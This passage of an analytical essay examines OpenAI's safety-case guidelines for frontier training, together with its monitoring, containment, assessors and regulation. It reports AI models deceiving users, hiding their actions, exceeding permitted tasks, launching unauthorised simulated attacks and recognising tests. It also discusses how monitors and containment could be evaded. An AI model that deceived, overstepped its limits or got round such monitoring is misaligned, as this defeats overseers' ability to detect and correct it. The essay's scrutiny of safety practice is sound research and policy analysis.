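| Alignment training | AI agents and people repair faulty tasks, so that the model does not earn rewards by cheating. Staff track whether it recognises tests, and set levels that would block the run. | The model recognises tests without showing it. |
| Containment | Red teams attack the model's restricted environment, using versions of the model saved during training. | A later version finds a gap that the earlier ones missed. |
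| Monitoring | Monitors catch nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. | A new kind of misbehaviour raises no alert. |

OpenAI also wants to hide the model's chain of thought from the automated graders that assign rewards, so that training does not teach the model to leave out suspicious reasoning. It would store records of agents' actions in a form nobody can alter, which protects later investigations against a deceptive model or a careless employee.

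Other guidelines concern the people who run the training. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of the guidelines by 卜 (Bu), reports that someone other than the safety case's author looks for flaws in it, writes a dissent and independently estimates the risk. The training team has to respond. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The executive in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case, which counts in their performance review. Internal oversight bodies can read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate it, such as a new security hole, the company should be ready to pause every affected run.

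The written dissent is a simpler version of the opposing team that Leveson's critique calls for, and it forces the training team to deal with at least one hostile reader. The dissenter still works for the same company, though, and may share its assumptions. The three vetoes also offer less protection than they seem to, because all three leaders read the same safety case and dissent and could all miss something that both documents omit.

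OpenAI's guidelines also cover whether a developer has identified all residual risks. A developer can list the risks that remain after each safeguard, but doing so does not show that the list is complete. OpenAI's older standard for releasing models, the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, does not specify how much risk may remain, either. It allows the company to deploy a highly capable model once it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and the same standard applies during development for the most dangerous capabilities.

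After a serious incident, researchers have to look for the cause in the model's training. They might repeat part of the training with one component removed, or rerun the model from the same point to see how often it misbehaves. Employees can ask for the original records and for samples of the misaligned model's behaviour. OpenAI would notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings once the investigation ends. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* also mentions a requirement that staff be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, such as generating training data or grading other models. Without this, a fault in one model could spread to its successors.

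Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, wants OpenAI to record an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. That seems a clear improvement, because a blocked attempt reveals as much about the model's aims as a successful one. A company that waits for successes will have fewer incidents to learn from, and they will be more harmful.

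### How a model moves from training to release

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the approach to three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model can advance to the next stage, safety reviewers must judge whether all the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach.

In the research stage, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's alignment, so it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of isolation. In internal deployment, employees can give the model access to the wider internet, company messages, code and infrastructure. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then relies more on alignment, protections built into the surrounding system and real-time monitoring. Outside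 users get access only after internal deployment.

As the model gains access, the safety case moves from what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument towards a trustworthiness argument. Mistakes therefore become more consequential just as the argument begins to depend on the model's good behaviour, which is harder to test than containment. OpenAI keeps several layers of protection so that the failure of one need not lead to harm, but a model that has learned to look well behaved could weaken both the alignment evidence and the monitoring.

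The approval process is also less definite in OpenAI's November account than in the September guidelines. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, "may" review the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), the advisory group assesses the residual risk and recommends whether a model is safe enough to deploy, and the company's leadership decides.

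Some of these procedures have already interrupted work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on the latest models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

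According to the August account, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. By November, the company had a central control that could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the August limits still apply, detection and human judgement could take an hour, so a faster switch would do little to prevent the late shutdowns that Carlucci and colleagues describe. Monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks.

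### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day it published the guidelines, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did not always disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

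This shows that unfavourable test results can stop a release at OpenAI, but not that a safety case can, because the company cited the test results as its reason and has not published a safety case for the model. Bad results can also justify withholding a model even if the tests are too insensitive for good results to justify releasing it.

The decision is a modest counterexample to Greenblatt's doubt that a company would stop when it could not show that its model was safe. It had drawbacks for OpenAI, since the announcement came the day before its annual developer conference and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI planned to train the same underlying model further and use it in later versions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business because users would not have liked the model.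 A harder test would be a model that is much more useful than its competitors and behaves well in every evaluation but lacks a convincing safety case.

The standard was also partly a comparison with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. A new model could be no worse than GPT-6 Astra and still be dangerous. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites a report by the British government's AI Security Institute, published the same day, which found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models and used fake identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

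### Who can check OpenAI's evidence?

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible. OpenAI says their work complements its safety cases.

Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. It will assess whether:

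- training gave the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong tests can draw out such behaviour;
- models have attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish its conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

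Both the assessors and the written dissents depend on employees willing to speak frankly. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. OpenAI responds in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but even if OpenAI's account is right, the guidelines will work less well if employees believe the other account.

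### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also promised arguments about risk, but some of these depend on a model's capabilities. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, the company would have to write an "affirmative case" once a model could automate enough AI research. The case would identify the most relevant risks from misaligned models and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for a safety case when a model reaches a "critical capability level", at which it could cause severe harm without safeguards. The case is to be made before public release and, for models that could greatly speed up AI research, before large-scale internal use.

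The table compares the three developers. Policies change often, so it combines the versions described here with how each company has acted.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The protections are sufficient for the next stage. | The risk of catastrophe from its models is low. | Safeguards have made the risk from a highly capable model manageable. |
| Risk accepted | "Sufficiently minimized" | "Acceptable"; in its 2025 sabotage report, "very low" but not negligible | "Manageable" |
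| Who approves | For training, senior leaders with individual vetoes; for release, the company's leadership | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer, with high-risk cases going to the board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust | Internal safety and compliance councils |
| Who outside sees the evidence | Four assessors, under agreements | METR for some reports; the public sees a redacted version | Mostly readers of what the company publishes |
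| What could reverse the decision | A new security hole, an unanswered alert or bad test results | New evidence or a higher estimate of risk in a later report | New red-team results or a new account of how harm could happen |

None of the phrases in the second row includes a number, so an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" allows more risk than Google DeepMind's "manageable". Buhl and colleagues' sketch sets a limit of one in ten million a year, which is specific enough for reviewers to dispute.

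A developer who waits for a capability threshold before writing the more demanding safety case saves effort on harmless models, but must first rely on tests showing that a model is below the threshold. These tests support an inability argument, and a developer who wrongly believes that argument may never write the safety case. The judgement can be close, as when METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks for documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run, which avoids this problem for training.

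Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It now publishes regular risk reports, which give reviewers such as METR an argument to examine. But it dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell behind, arguing that this would achieve little if less careful competitors carried on. Greenblatt had made a similar point about responsible companies. A report can therefore reveal an unacceptable risk without committing Anthropic to stop training.

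### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release new models. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law does not require a safety case, and developers do not have to persuade an official that the remaining risk is acceptable before they release a model.

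The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to show that they comply. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold. The report is a safety case in most respects, although the developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk and does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve it.

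The British government has promoted AI safety cases through research instead of requiring them. In 2023 it set up what is now the AI Security Institute and said then that the institute was not a regulator.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the Californian and European rules. Its risk assessments apply to released models and, in some cases, to models in internal use that might get round human oversight. The September guidelines start earlier, before a training run, so they seem to go beyond what OpenAI thinks the law demands. The company could presumably weaken them without breaking the law.

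Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but he considers it negligent to leave such decisions to any private company. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release, because competitors have strong financial reasons to choose differently from OpenAI. A regulator would also need staff who could judge the evidence, and Leveson found such staff lacking in some older industries.

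### Is an incomplete standard worth using?

Mowshowitz thinks that even a developer who did everything on OpenAI's list would not have a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about what he calls "the enumeration pattern", presumably the habit of listing known problems and dealing with them one at a time. Good evidence for every safeguard on the list would support the top-level claim only if the developer also had reason to think that nothing important was missing. This is harder to show for more capable systems, because they may find ways to cause harm that their developers haven't thought of.

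He would still like OpenAI to follow the list, and considers full compliance far better than current practice. The case for following it is strong if training will continue anyway. Recent incidents have mostly involved problems the list covers, such as agents that get past restrictions or exceed their permissions. Vetoes and automatic pauses can stop a training run even if nobody has a complete argument for safety, and written records give later reviewers something to criticise.

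The main danger is that people will forget that the standard is incomplete. The Nimrod's safety case, for example, reassured people partly because it existed. In September, safety cases were an ideal that OpenAI was building towards. By November, it listed them among the new processes it had introduced and wrote that these requirements gave it greater confidence to move forward. OpenAI may have made real progress in those two months, but outsiders can't judge because it has not published a completed safety case.

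OpenAI accepts that some systems may be too advanced for its safeguards. It has proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, which would rise only as safeguards improve (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The company warns that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

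OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. Perplexity is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger by itself, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out plans without making it better at predicting text. The comparison would therefore depend heavily on the other tests, and somebody would have to decide whether a developer's monitoring was good enough to go further. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which might make that decision. If the same companies pay for it and choose its members, it will need some other source of independence before its approval can count as outside evidence.
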